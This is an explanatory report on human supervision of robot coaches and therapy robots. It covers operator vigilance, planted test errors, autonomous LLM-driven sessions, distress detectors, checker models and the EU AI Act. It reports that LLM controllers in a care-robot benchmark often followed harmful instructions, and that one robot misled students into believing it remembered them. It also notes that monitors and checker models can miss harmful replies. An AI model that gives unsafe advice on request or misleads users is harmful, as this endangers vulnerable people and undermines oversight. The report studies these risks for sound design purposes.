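Breaks have the best evidence of any remedy for the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's experiment, volunteers who rested for half an hour after the first half-hour of the task recovered completely. Much shorter pauses can help too. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people monitored a clock-like dial and also responded to flashes of light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses.

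Having supervisors work half an hour on and half an hour off would double the number needed, which is unrealistic for a gym. Pauses of 30 seconds take up only about 9% of the time. In a Couch to 5km session, the instructor could take them during the warm-up and the easier walks, and the robot would make only its fixed announcements until the instructor looked back.

Having operators swap jobs would keep more people productive. However, Mackworth's volunteers rested, and moving from one demanding screen to another may not have the same effect. Switching from monitoring to something active, such as stretching with a runner, would be better. Swapping between sessions would also be better, because a supervisor who takes over halfway through a run may be more alert but won't know what has happened so far.

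A noticeable interruption can improve monitoring even without rest. When Mackworth phoned some volunteers after an hour to urge them to try harder, their performance rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made it worse until then. Warning other volunteers in advance about a supposed danger period made no difference. A poster telling gym instructors to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help much, but a brief visit from a colleague might.

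### Fewer and clearer prompts

Reducing the number of proposals should help with both tiredness and vigilance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes the rate of background events as probably the most powerful influence on monitoring performance, and detection improves when that rate is slower. People also detect a larger share of signals when signals are more common. Senft and colleagues' operator, who had too little time to judge each proposal, would probably have benefited on both counts.

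Suppose a robot coach makes 60 proposals in a session, and three are bad. If all three are jokes or calls to speed up, and only ten proposals are of those types, the software could send just those ten to the instructor. The share of bad proposals among those the instructor reviews would rise from 5% to 30%, and the instructor could watch the runner for the rest of the session. This works only if the designers are right about which types are harmless.

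People monitor better when events arrive at regular intervals, because they can relax in between. Signals are easier to detect the longer they last, up to about four seconds, and people are generally better at monitoring sounds than sights. A proposal for a risky action should therefore come with a sound and stay on the tablet for at least four seconds.

### Planted test errors

A gym could measure how many of a robot coach's errors its instructors catch by planting some, much as airport security adds fake weapons to X-ray images. The software would occasionally propose something clearly wrong, such as telling a runner with a very high heart rate to speed up. If the instructor didn't reject the proposal, the software would cancel it before the runner heard it and show the instructor what they had missed.

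The evidence for planting errors is indirect but fairly strong. Planted errors make bad proposals more common, and Baddeley and Colquhoun found in 1969 that people detect more signals when signals are more frequent. People also give more false alarms, so an instructor would refuse more good proposals, but this does little harm when the remarks are unimportant. Mackworth found that feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in detection over time. Planted errors make immediate feedback possible because the correct response is already stored in the software.

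By planting four errors per session, the gym would reach 50 in about 13 sessions. If the instructor caught 40 of them, the gym could estimate the instructor's detection rate at 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice a fall to 56%. But planted errors will probably be more obvious than real ones, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit on the rate for real errors.

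Practice at spotting frequent errors may also have a lasting benefit. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. An instructor could therefore practice on recorded sessions with many mistakes before supervising a robot that rarely makes any.

### Detecting fatigue automatically

Software that recognises a tired operator is not yet reliable. Liang and colleagues built a system that combined heart signals, arm movements and video of the face. It identified the operator's state correctly only 25.9% of the time, though it did better than the other systems they tried. Operators spent most of their time focused, so software that always output "focused" would probably have scored higher. Detecting a single state such as fatigue might be easier than telling several apart, but Liang and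 colleagues didn't report how well their system did that.

The psychomotor vigilance task, a short reaction test, has a better record. A timer starts at unpredictable moments, and the person stops it as fast as possible. *The vigilance decrement* reports that the test is very sensitive to lost sleep, even in a three-minute version. Given before a shift, it would identify an operator who had slept badly, but it couldn't predict whether a well-rested operator would lose concentration 20 minutes into a session.

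Performance during the work is probably a better guide to that. Odoh and colleagues' results support measuring the speed of control, and a service can easily record reply times, unanswered proposals and missed test errors. A sensible use of these records would be to offer operators breaks. If they are used for discipline, operators may start tapping buttons just to look attentive.

### Shared control

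Sharing control with the robot reduces the work of operating it, as He and colleagues' results show, but can make the other three problems worse. As the robot does more, the operator is left mostly watching and has more reason to trust it. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest keeping the operator involved in some decisions.

One way to help supervisors notice failures is to give them back control from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had volunteers briefly take over an automated monitoring task partway through their work. Afterwards, the volunteers were better at noticing the automation's failures.

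An instructor could choose all of the robot coach's remarks for one interval in each session. The instructor would then have to pay attention to how the runner was doing, and would be better prepared to take over later. The interval should come about halfway through, before the most tiring part of the run. This would add a few minutes of work per session, so an instructor who supervises several robots at once could do it with only one of them at a time.

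## Coaches that run without a live operator

Supervisors get tired and miss things, so a gym or clinic might prefer to let its robot coach run alone and have staff prepare sessions and read the records afterwards. Software then has to make every choice the operator used to make, including when to stop.

### A ten-minute session, step by step

*VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) describes a coach that ran without a live operator, a child-like humanoid robot 90 centimetres tall. The robot led employees of a technology company through short wellbeing exercises, such as recalling something they were grateful for. A researcher showed each employee into a meeting room and left.

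1. The robot explains the exercise and asks for a good memory from the past week.
2. A microphone and a camera record the answer. Software turns the speech into text, measures how long the person talked, estimates from the face how positive they feel, and looks for signs that the conversation has gone wrong.
3. A decision program picks one of three moves: summarise what the person said, ask a follow-up question, or ask for another memory.
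4. ChatGPT receives the conversation so far, with an instruction that matches the chosen move, and writes the reply.
5. A moderation program screens both the person's answer and ChatGPT's reply for content such as self-harm or sex. If the person's answer fails, the robot ends the session and says it will call the researcher.
6. Otherwise the robot speaks the reply and listens again. After eight turns it closes the session.

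The software logs the transcript, the moves it chose, and its readings of the person's face and voice.

The decision program first learned from recordings of a human coach, then kept learning separately for each employee. Its reward added a score for how positive the employee's face looked to a score for how long the employee spoke, both compared with what was normal. This makes sense for a gratitude exercise, but with someone who is grieving, it could teach the robot to avoid questions that make the person look sad, even if a good coach would ask those questions.

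The moderation step also responds poorly to mentions of self-harm. If an employee mentioned harming themselves, the robot would say "I found your answer very inappropriate" and then stop. A researcher was in the building and could have come quickly, but a kinder message would have been easy to write.

### Stored replies and generated ones

Robots that respond to whatever a user says are fairly new. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) reviewed 27 randomised trials and found no robot that spontaneously changed its words in response to what participants said.

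Coaches with stored replies can still adapt what they ask the user to do. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) put a small table-top robot in autistic children's homes, where it led games about emotions, other people's viewpoints and putting things in order. The software made a game harder when a child got more than 75% of the answers right and easier when the child got less than 25% right.

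Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (2019). Their robot, Kiwi, played a space explorer who needed an autistic child's help with maths games on a tablet. For each of ten games, the software had to find the best of five difficulty levels. A game at level 4 earned a reward of 4 if the child coped and −4 if they made too many mistakes, so the software moved towards the hardest level the child could manage. The software needed more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, before its choices began to settle, whereas the 75% rule can adjust after a single game.

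Designers can vet stored replies, but they can't foresee every situation in which the robot will use them. In *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being*, Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues (2023) gave students a robot that asked how their day was going and classified the answer as positive or negative. It might reply to a negative answer with "Oh, sorry to hear that. I'm sure things will get better soon." That would be fine if the student had sat through a dull lecture, but awful if someone in their family had died.

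Users also notice when a robot isn't responding to them. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) built a robot that leads people with dementia through cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses conversation and light puzzles meant to exercise memory and language. They generated all of the robot's lines before the study. Speaking about his answers, one user said, "I expected it to react".

Language models can adapt a conversation in ways that a stored script cannot. In *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a two- or three-sentence description of an exercise, told it that it was a therapist, and let it run the conversation. The exercises came from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to spot and change unhelpful thoughts. Two clinicians who read a sample of transcripts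 found that the model kept closely to the exercise at first and then departed from it when appropriate, for instance to discuss what was stopping a student from taking part.

Spitale and colleagues let ChatGPT write many of the sentences but fixed the opening, the close and the three possible moves, partly because practitioners had advised them to limit how much the robot's words could vary. Both of these coaches used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

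### What happened over days and weeks

Researchers have left autonomous coaches with users for up to several weeks, but somebody else was usually around.

| Study | Users | Length | Other people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scassellati and colleagues | 12 autistic children | 30 days at home | A carer in each session, and a 24-hour helpline |
| Clabaugh and colleagues | 17 autistic children | 41 days at home on average | Families, and researchers who set up the robot and held regular interviews |
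| Jeong and colleagues | 35 students | Seven short sessions in dormitory rooms | Researchers who delivered the robot and explained it |
| Spitale and colleagues | 17 employees | Four weekly sessions at work | Two researchers monitoring from another room |
| Kian and colleagues | 14 students with a robot | 15 days at home | Researchers close enough to fix faults quickly |
| Akinrintoyo and Salomons | 9 people with dementia | One week at home | Carers for some users, and a researcher on the first day where possible |

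As in Maure and Bruno's review, "autonomous" doesn't mean that the user was alone, either here or in the treadmill coach's 28 autonomous sessions.

Scassellati and colleagues had the smoothest deployment. Their robots ran for 279 sessions and 127 hours without a researcher stepping in. Families called the helpline eight times, six of them only to check that they were using the system correctly. The other two calls came after an online software library suddenly disappeared. Careful preparation probably explains why there was only one technical call for every 140 sessions. The team had tested the robot in their own homes, cut the start-up to four button presses and added backup power supplies. Even so, one of the 14 enrolled families dropped out because of trouble with the installation.

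Over the month with the robot, the children's average score for joint attention with an adult, measured without the robot present, rose from 15.7 to 20.9. It had not changed significantly in the month before. A month after the robot left, the average was 18.2, which was no longer significantly above the starting point. Only nine children had the data for this comparison and there was no control group, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain, and it may last only while the robot stays.

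Kiwi's users gained about seven points on each of two standard maths tests. Again there was no comparison group, and all the children were also in full-time education. Because of technical problems, Clabaugh and colleagues had enough usable video and audio from only seven of the 17 children. *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* also reports occasional technical problems in an earlier home trial with eight autistic children.

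In the dormitories, the students' average wellbeing score rose from 21.3 to 26.0 out of a possible 42. Jeong and colleagues had no control group either, though they note that students' wellbeing normally falls during a term. Of the 34 students whose interviews they analysed, 28 complained about the system, mostly about delays caused by slow wireless networks. One said the robot could hang for an hour before starting an exercise.

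Kian and colleagues did have comparison groups, and distress fell more with worksheets than with the robot. Over 15 days, average distress scores fell from 67.4 to 58.6 among students with the robot and from 64.1 to 46.3 among those who typed answers into ordinary CBT worksheets. A chatbot that used the same language model produced no significant change. The robot did better at calming people in the short term. Anxiety was significantly lower after the session on five of the eight compulsory days, compared with two days for the chatbot and none for the worksheets. But the robot group started more anxious than the chatbot group, so its anxiety had further to fall, and each group had only 12 to 14 students.

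### Missed sessions in the dementia study

The dementia study is the best evidence on what goes wrong when a robot is left with people who need a lot of help. Akinrintoyo and Salomons asked each of the nine users to do one session a day for a week. The users completed 31 sessions, on 26 of the 63 possible days. The table lists the reasons for the 37 missed days.

| Reason | Sessions missed |
|---|---|
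| No carer available to help | 10 |
| Technical failure, such as lost power or internet | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Difficulty with the tablet | 6 |
| Other plans, such as visiting grandchildren | 6 |

A 98-year-old man who lived alone and depended on a carer didn't complete any. One woman couldn't make the swiping movement that unlocked the tablet.

A remote operator could have unlocked the tablet and might have talked somebody through plugging the robot back in, but can't replace a carer who isn't in the house. The robot could lead the therapy without a trained person, but some users still needed someone, trained or not, to help them start it. Anyone planning such a service should probably budget for short home visits before paying for live monitoring.

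Akinrintoyo and Salomons argue that their users did well compared with people whose carers lead the therapy. In a large trial of carer-led therapy, only 40% of pairs managed at least two of the three weekly sessions. But that figure and theirs measure different things, and a week is too short to tell whether people would keep going.

Newer hardware seems able to run for a week at home. *Introducing M* (2026) reports that ten families used a storytelling robot that runs on generative AI while researchers monitored its use remotely. One motor failed, but the rest of the system kept working. *ELLA* (2026) describes the storytelling software and its eight-day trial, and lists the short duration as a limitation. The robots recorded 14 hours of interaction in all, or about 84 minutes per family. This is far too little to detect rare harmful remarks, even if it is enough to reveal a weak motor.

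### Mishearing and bad timing

Kian and colleagues tried seven open-source speech recognition programs, but none handled their students' range of accents well, so they had everyone type instead. Akinrintoyo and Salomons used a version of Whisper adapted to the pauses and broken sentences common in dementia.

An operator listening to the session would catch most of the robot's mishearings, because its reply wouldn't fit what the user had said. Many users would catch them too, and could repeat themselves. A user with dementia may be confused by the reply instead, so the case for having an operator listen is stronger for these users.

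Bad timing is more common and harder for an operator to fix. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) describes a study by Irfan and colleagues in which older Swedish adults talked with a robot that used GPT-3.5. The robot often interrupted them and was sometimes slow, repetitive or incoherent. Some employees in Spitale and colleagues' study also complained of interruptions and long waits. For several students in Kian and colleagues' study, the robot tried to end the conversation before they had finished.

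An operator notices an interruption by the robot only after it has happened. Miniota and colleagues' measurements also showed that operators who press buttons are slow to respond. An operator could keep a session going after the robot tried to end it, but it makes more sense to have the robot repair its other mistakes itself. *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024) describes how researchers designed such repairs with a professional coach and people who had used a robot coach at work.

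### Wrong feedback on an exercise

The dementia robot judged answers by matching text, so someone who was shown the Eiffel Tower and called it "that iron thing in Paris" might fail the match despite clearly knowing what it was. The designers limited the effect of such errors by having the robot never say an answer was wrong. Instead, it said something like "You're close" and then gave the answer. A live operator would have recognised more correct answers, but the gain would have been small.

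Kiwi's mistakes had worse effects. Among the seven children with usable recordings, those who ended up at the easier levels had been less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues think this was because the software had given them many games that were too hard before it settled on a level. A therapist in the room would have seen this in the first session and lowered the difficulty, but wouldn't need to attend all the later sessions. The therapist could choose the starting level, or the software could use a quick rule like the 75% one until it has enough data to learn from.

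For a physical exercise coach, it matters whether errors are scattered or repeated. Suppose the software classifies 95% of a user's squats correctly. In a session of 60 squats, it makes about three mistakes, and if these are random, the user still gets mostly correct feedback. But if the camera is at a bad angle, the coach may praise the same dangerous knee position 60 times. An operator watching live would catch this early in the set. A physiotherapist who watched a minute of video that evening would catch it before the second session, which may be soon enough for light exercise but too late for someone recovering from surgery.

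A reviewer who reads only the log will miss whatever the robot couldn't sense, such as the stroke patient's empty hand, so the record has to include information from a source other than the robot's sensors.

### Unsafe advice

A language model can invent dangerous advice or be talked into giving it, unlike a robot that can say only what somebody has approved. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 language models as controllers of a simulated care robot, using 270 harmful instructions based on medical ethics, in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models whose weights anyone can download. Among the downloadable models, larger and newer ones did better. Training on medical text brought no significant benefit overall, and a safety prompt reduced violations only modestly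 among the least safe models.

These instructions were deliberately harmful, so the figures don't measure how often a coach would give bad advice to a runner who just wants to finish a session. But they suggest that a cheap downloadable model with a safety prompt isn't a sensible way to control a robot in a sick person's home, where any visitor can give it orders.

An operator who reads each reply before the robot speaks would recognise most of the dangerous advice, but has only about a second to catch it. Restricting what the robot can do is more dependable. A robot running coach could use a language model for chat and leave speed changes to a separate program, which allows "speed up" only if a heart-rate monitor shows a safe reading and the runner hasn't reported pain. The model then can't change the workout, whatever it writes. It could still tell the runner to ignore a sore knee, so the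 chat needs checking too.

Other bad replies seem harmless when read on their own. Kian and colleagues' robot sometimes said things like "Let's talk about this next time", although its software kept nothing between sessions, and some students came to believe that it remembered them. A therapist operating the robot would have known not to say this, but someone checking individual replies for safety would have had no reason to object.

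### Missed distress

Spitale and colleagues' system stopped a session and called the researcher when its moderation program flagged the text. It also estimated how the person felt from their face, but used this only to choose the next move, so an employee who said "I'm fine" while close to tears would not have triggered a call.

A live operator, especially a therapist who knew the user, would be more likely than an autonomous coach to notice that the user was at risk. The existing trials provide little evidence on this because the researchers screened out the people most at risk. Spitale and colleagues turned away eight of 25 volunteers who scored above the mild range for anxiety or depression. Kian and colleagues excluded students with moderately severe or severe depression. Both decisions were right for an untested system, but a service open to anyone will have users like those the researchers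 excluded.

Students in Kian and colleagues' study filled in an anxiety questionnaire before and after each session. The researchers used the answers to measure the robot's effect, but the software could easily also alert a clinician whenever a student's score rose sharply. Some students who used the robot reported feeling worse after dwelling on their problems. The questionnaire would miss students who hide how they feel or switch the robot off halfway, so an abandoned session should also trigger an alert.

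### A detector that never went off

Spitale and colleagues also tried to detect interaction ruptures, moments when the user feels awkward or reacts to a robot's mistake. A rupture is milder than distress, but the results show that a detector of feelings developed in one setting can perform badly in another.

The researchers trained the detector on recordings of an earlier robot coach. In testing, 81% of its alarms were correct (its precision), and it found 53% of the ruptures (its recall). They chose the version with the highest precision, even though it missed almost half the ruptures, because a human coach advised them that apologising for a problem that hadn't occurred could do real damage in a session.

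In the company, the detector found no ruptures. The researchers then checked five randomly chosen video clips and saw about three ruptures per session on average, mostly short interruptions and delays. If that average held for all of the roughly 68 sessions, there were about 200 ruptures, and the detector would have found about 100 of them if it had worked as it did in testing.

The 81% figure would also probably be lower in real use. The researchers had removed some of the ordinary moments from their data, apparently until they were about as common as ruptures. With equal numbers of each, 81% precision and 53% recall imply that the detector raised a false alarm in about 12% of ordinary moments. If only one moment in 20 contains a rupture, then in 1,000 moments the detector would find 27 of the 50 ruptures and raise about 118 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

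Anyone buying software that detects distress should ask for its miss rate and false alarm rate, measured among people like their own users and with distress as common as it is in real use. A report that the software detected no problems is weak evidence unless a person has also checked some of the recordings. Spitale and colleagues did this check and published it.

### A second model that checks the replies

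Kian and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-3.5 check each reply before the student saw or heard it. They asked it a yes-or-no question, whether the therapist's advice was problematic. They wrote more than 200 examples of bad therapeutic replies and kept the prompt that performed best on them. The first copy produced no problematic replies in the laboratory pilot, so they couldn't measure from the pilot how many of its real mistakes the checker would miss.

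Suppose a coach drafts 10,000 replies, ten of them harmful, and the checker catches 80% of the harmful ones, so users hear two. If the checker also wrongly blocks 2% of the good replies, the robot has to replace about 200 of them with something blander. That tradeoff seems good for therapy, and perhaps for exercise too.

But this assumes the checker would catch 80% of the mistakes the coach actually makes. Examples that researchers write tend to be obviously bad. The harmful replies a model produces on its own often look reasonable in context, and another copy of the same model may well miss the problem. If the checker catches only half of these, users hear five harmful replies instead of two. A different model would probably miss fewer of them, and checking the whole conversation would catch problems that build over several turns.

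Checking also takes time. Spitale and colleagues say their moderation step added to the robot's delays, which were among the things users disliked most. A coach could shorten the wait by checking only generated sentences and not already approved phrases such as "well done".

### Stop buttons and calls for help

Users can stop a robot themselves if the controls suit them. The students in Jeong and colleagues' study could tell their robot to sleep or turn it to face away, but for many this wasn't enough. Some woke up because it moved, and others disliked being watched. The researchers now plan a hat that covers the robot's cameras and puts it to sleep. A physical control like this also seems right for frail users, because one person in the dementia study couldn't unlock a tablet.

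The robot needs someone to call about serious problems and those the user doesn't notice. At the company, two researchers were down the corridor. In Kian and colleagues' study, students saw the student health helpline number at the end of every session but had to call it themselves. A robot in a home can keep a promise to call for help only if someone is on duty to answer.

That person could cover many homes if alarms were rare. Suppose 200 people each have one session a day, and one session in 500 includes something a clinician should deal with at once. That comes to one real alarm every two and a half days. If the software also raises a false alarm in 1% of sessions, the clinician gets two false alarms a day, or five for every real one, which is manageable. At a false alarm rate of 12%, there would be 24 a day, and the clinician might stop taking them seriously.

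### Reading the records afterwards

How well after-session review works depends on how much the reviewer reads. In Kian and colleagues' study, two clinicians read about 10% of the transcripts, chosen at random, to judge whether the model was following the exercises. This is a reasonable way to assess typical quality but a poor way to find rare harm. If three sessions in the study had gone badly wrong, a random 10% sample would have missed all three about 73% of the time.

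A reviewer has to read about 150 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of sessions at least once. Reading every session soon becomes impractical. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) analyses 4,352 messages exchanged in one week between students and a wellbeing coach based on a language model. Reading them all once, at ten seconds each, would take about 12 hours.

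A better plan is to read some sessions that show warning signs and others chosen at random. Warning signs could include an early end, a reply the checker blocked, a rise in anxiety or any mention of pain. The random sessions show problems that those signs miss. Software can sort the sessions, and current language models could summarise each one for the reviewer, though a summary by the model that ran the session may omit the same things it overlooked at the time.

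Reviewing sessions also requires a record, which users may not want. Akinrintoyo and Salomons collected no video and stored all their data inside the home, which protected people with dementia but meant that nobody elsewhere could watch how a session had gone. Some students in Jeong and colleagues' study were unsure when their robot was recording, despite repeated explanations, and their roommates and guests were often more worried than they were. A coach could keep the transcript and exercise results by default and, with the user's agreement, save video only for the few minutes around an alarm. If a problem failed to set off an alarm, the reviewer would have only the transcript and exercise results.

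## Disclosure, responsibility and the law

Users may know that a robot coach keeps a transcript but not whether anyone was listening during the session. The robot looks and sounds much the same whether a person or a program chooses its words, so users depend on someone telling them which it is.

### What researchers told users

A person controlled at least part of the robot in 22 of the 70 studies Maure and Bruno examined, and users knew this beforehand in ten (45.5%). In eight of those ten, the users controlled the robot themselves. Someone else controlled it in the other 14 studies, and users knew this in only two. Both of those robots showed the operator's face on a screen. A carer used one to visit older people at home, and a police officer used the other to speak to a colleague playing a member of the public. So users knew in none of the nine studies where a researcher controlled the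 robot.

Researchers keep this secret because people may treat a robot differently if they know that a person is operating it. Researchers can also explain the deception when the experiment ends. A clinic that uses a robot every week isn't testing how people behave towards an autonomous machine, and it has no such end point.

Maure and Bruno also recorded whether users knew what the robot could sense and do. Researchers explained this explicitly in 24.3% of the 70 studies, let users find out in a warm-up session in 32.9%, and did neither in 42.9%. These figures slightly overstate how often users were informed, because they counted the robot's abilities as known in four studies where the researchers tested it on themselves. The explanation can be short. One robot began by describing its sensors and functions, and in another study the experimenter showed children the robot while it was switched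 off and told them that motors made it move.

The main argument for explaining what a robot can do is that people expect a humanoid to have human abilities. One parent who had used a storytelling robot at home complained that "you do not really know if it is really understanding you". Users may also assume too much about an autonomous coach, like the students in Kian and colleagues' study who believed that the robot remembered them. This can be dangerous during exercise, because a runner who thinks the coach can see a limp may keep running until it says "slow down".

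Maure and Bruno give two arguments against disclosure. First, an explanation might spoil part of the appeal of Paro, a robotic baby seal that does little and leaves people to imagine the rest. Second, telling users that a person controls the robot doesn't change that fact, and users may not understand or believe it. Maure and Bruno conclude that the effect of telling users is still unclear.

The argument about Paro seems weak for a coach, because people act on what a coach tells them. The other argument is a reason to explain more than once, especially to children who know that a therapist is holding a tablet but don't connect it with the robot's voice. Some therapists interviewed for *Beyond the Session* found that children told the robot more than they told adults. If a child confides in the robot because no adult seems to be listening, the therapist has learned a secret under false pretences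 and may have to act on it. An explanation such as "Anna helps the robot talk" would be enough for most six-year-olds.

### Who can see and hear the user

The arrangements also differ in who has access to the room.

| Arrangement | Who can see or hear the user | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | The operator, throughout | Who the operator is and where they are |
| Approve-or-veto supervision | The operator, throughout | That a person is watching even when the software chooses the words |
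| On-call supervision | The operator, at unpredictable moments | When someone connects, and whether they can do so without a request |
| After-session review | A reviewer, later | What the robot records, who reads it and when they delete it |

On-call supervision is the hardest to explain. Random checks are one of the few ways to find mistakes that a robot doesn't report, but they let a stranger look into someone's living room without warning. The robot could announce that an operator is connecting, show a light while they are connected, and let the user refuse. Owners of 1X robots at least know when to expect a remote worker if they scheduled the session themselves. Visitors and roommates haven't agreed to be watched, so the light matters for them too.

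Removing the operator doesn't necessarily make a session private. Maure and Bruno point out that robots often lack the computing power to run speech recognition or a language model, so they send the user's words to an online service. A user may be more comfortable with one known therapist listening than with several companies storing the conversation. Smaller models that run on the robot avoid much of this problem.

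### Who is responsible for a bad instruction

Suppose the treadmill coach tells a runner with a sore knee to speed up, and the runner gets hurt. Maure and Bruno note that designers sometimes prefer less autonomous robots because it is then clearer who is to blame. But the person who is easiest to blame may have had little chance to prevent the injury.

If the instructor chose "speed up" himself, and he knew about the runner's knee or could have noticed it, he is the obvious person to hold responsible. The designers share the responsibility if the runner had reported pain and the tablet didn't show it.

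If the robot proposed the action and the instructor let it pass, the log alone isn't enough to determine who was responsible. That also depends on how long the proposal was on the screen and what else the instructor had to do at the time. If he was supervising so many robot coaches that he had only a few seconds for each proposal, whoever designed his job effectively decided that many proposals would go unchecked.

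If an operator was on call and the robot never called them, they couldn't have known that something was wrong. The operator can fairly answer for how they handle the robot's requests, while the service answers for when the robot calls for help and for the decision to leave most of each session unwatched. If the operator had agreed to watch the runner but was reading their own messages, the lapse is theirs, although their employer should have expected some lapses.

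Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures. The person protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A refuse button can put an instructor in this position, because the company can always say that the instructor could have pressed it.

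Testing instructors with planted errors would make that defence harder. If a gym knows from these tests that instructors miss many bad proposals, and changes nothing, it has accepted that such proposals will reach runners. The gym could also record whether each proposal appeared on the screen and whether the instructor was busy with another robot. These records would help show whether an instructor who missed a bad proposal had been careless.

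European guidance places a deployer's duties under the EU's AI Act on the organisation rather than on individual workers. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or have it developed and market it under their own name, from deployers, which use one professionally. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, and the employer remains the deployer if it brings in contractors or freelancers. A gym therefore can't pass these duties to its instructor or to a remote operator it hires by the hour. But the guidelines are not binding, and an injured runner might still sue the instructor for negligence under national law.

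### The rules as of December 2026

None of the main rules simply says that someone must watch a robot coach. Each covers some coaches and leaves out others.

| Rule | Coaches it covers | Applies from | Does it require a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, disclosure (Article 50) | Those that use AI to interact with people | 2 August 2026 | No |
| AI Act, ban on inferring emotions (Article 5) | Those used at work or in education | 2 February 2025 | No, and adding a supervisor doesn't lift the ban |
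| AI Act, human oversight (Article 14) | Those classed as high-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, someone able to monitor and stop the system while it is in use |
| EU medical device rules | Those intended to treat a condition | Already in force | No general duty to supervise live, but the manufacturer must review experience after sale |
| Illinois therapy law | Those offering mental or behavioural health therapy | 1 August 2025 | Yes, a licensed professional must conduct the therapy |

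The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so many of the experiments described earlier would fall outside it even in the EU.

### Disclosure under the AI Act

Article 50 applies to robot gym coaches as well as therapy robots. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must give this information clearly, in an accessible form, and no later than the first interaction.

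People can see that Pepper is a robot but not whether software or a person is choosing its words, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the exception, especially with children or people with dementia. The European Commission's guidelines say providers must keep informing people throughout the system's life, so a notice to the first user wouldn't cover a grandchild who talks to the robot a month later.

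Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to disclose the AI, but it doesn't cover hidden human operators. A robot coach could truthfully tell a user that it runs on AI, and an operator could later take over without telling the user. EU data protection law partly fills this gap, because an organisation that collects video of someone must generally tell them who is using it and why. The simplest solution would be for the robot to disclose both the AI and the operator in one sentence: "I'm a computer program, and sometimes a member of staff listens and speaks for me."

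### Inferring emotions at work and in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Another firm, Freshfields, explains that the ban is mainly meant to prevent discrimination and intrusion where power is unequal, as between an employer and its staff.

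EU law now bans AI that judges people's moods from their faces at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that gave its staff a coach like Spitale and colleagues', which analysed faces this way, would probably break the law, since a gratitude exercise is hardly a medical or safety measure. It could keep the exercise and remove the facial analysis. A robot that treats autistic children in a school has a better claim to the medical exception, but an ordinary robot tutor that checks whether pupils look happy does not. A teacher can still judge a pupil's mood by eye, because the ban covers only AI.

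According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidance counts anger, happiness, sadness and fear among the emotions. The Act's preamble treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so a coach in a company gym may still look for signs of exhaustion. This distinction also protects remote operators. Their employer may use software to detect tiredness, but would need a medical or safety reason to use software that also looks for frustration or sadness, as Liang and colleagues' did.

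Inferring emotions is legal outside work and education, but organisations that do it must tell the people concerned. A coach that infers emotions is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's human oversight duty, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

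The EU AI Act requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but doesn't specify how closely anyone must watch. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other systems have no similar requirement, so Article 14 probably doesn't require a person to approve each of a robot's remarks. On-call supervision could be enough for a low-risk exercise, as long as the operator can see what is happening and stop the robot. Reviewing sessions afterwards probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because oversight has to be possible during use. A stop button for the user probably wouldn't be enough either, because deployers must assign oversight to people with suitable training, authority and support.

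*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of mentioning automation bias in the law. An instructor supervising a robot coach can be fully aware of automation bias and still miss a bad proposal. A provider could satisfy the law's wording with a paragraph in the manual, without making the instructor's job any easier.

Most simple running coaches probably aren't high-risk. The main exceptions infer emotions from the face or voice. The Act's list also includes AI that evaluates learning outcomes in education, even when the evaluation is used to steer what a pupil does next. A school's robot tutor that adjusts difficulty to a child's answers could therefore be high-risk. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but must document its assessment.

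A coach can also be high-risk because of the product it is part of. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed this criterion in July. AI used only for convenience or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. This exemption would cover software that chooses jokes, but probably not software that controls the treadmill's speed. Under the regulation, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

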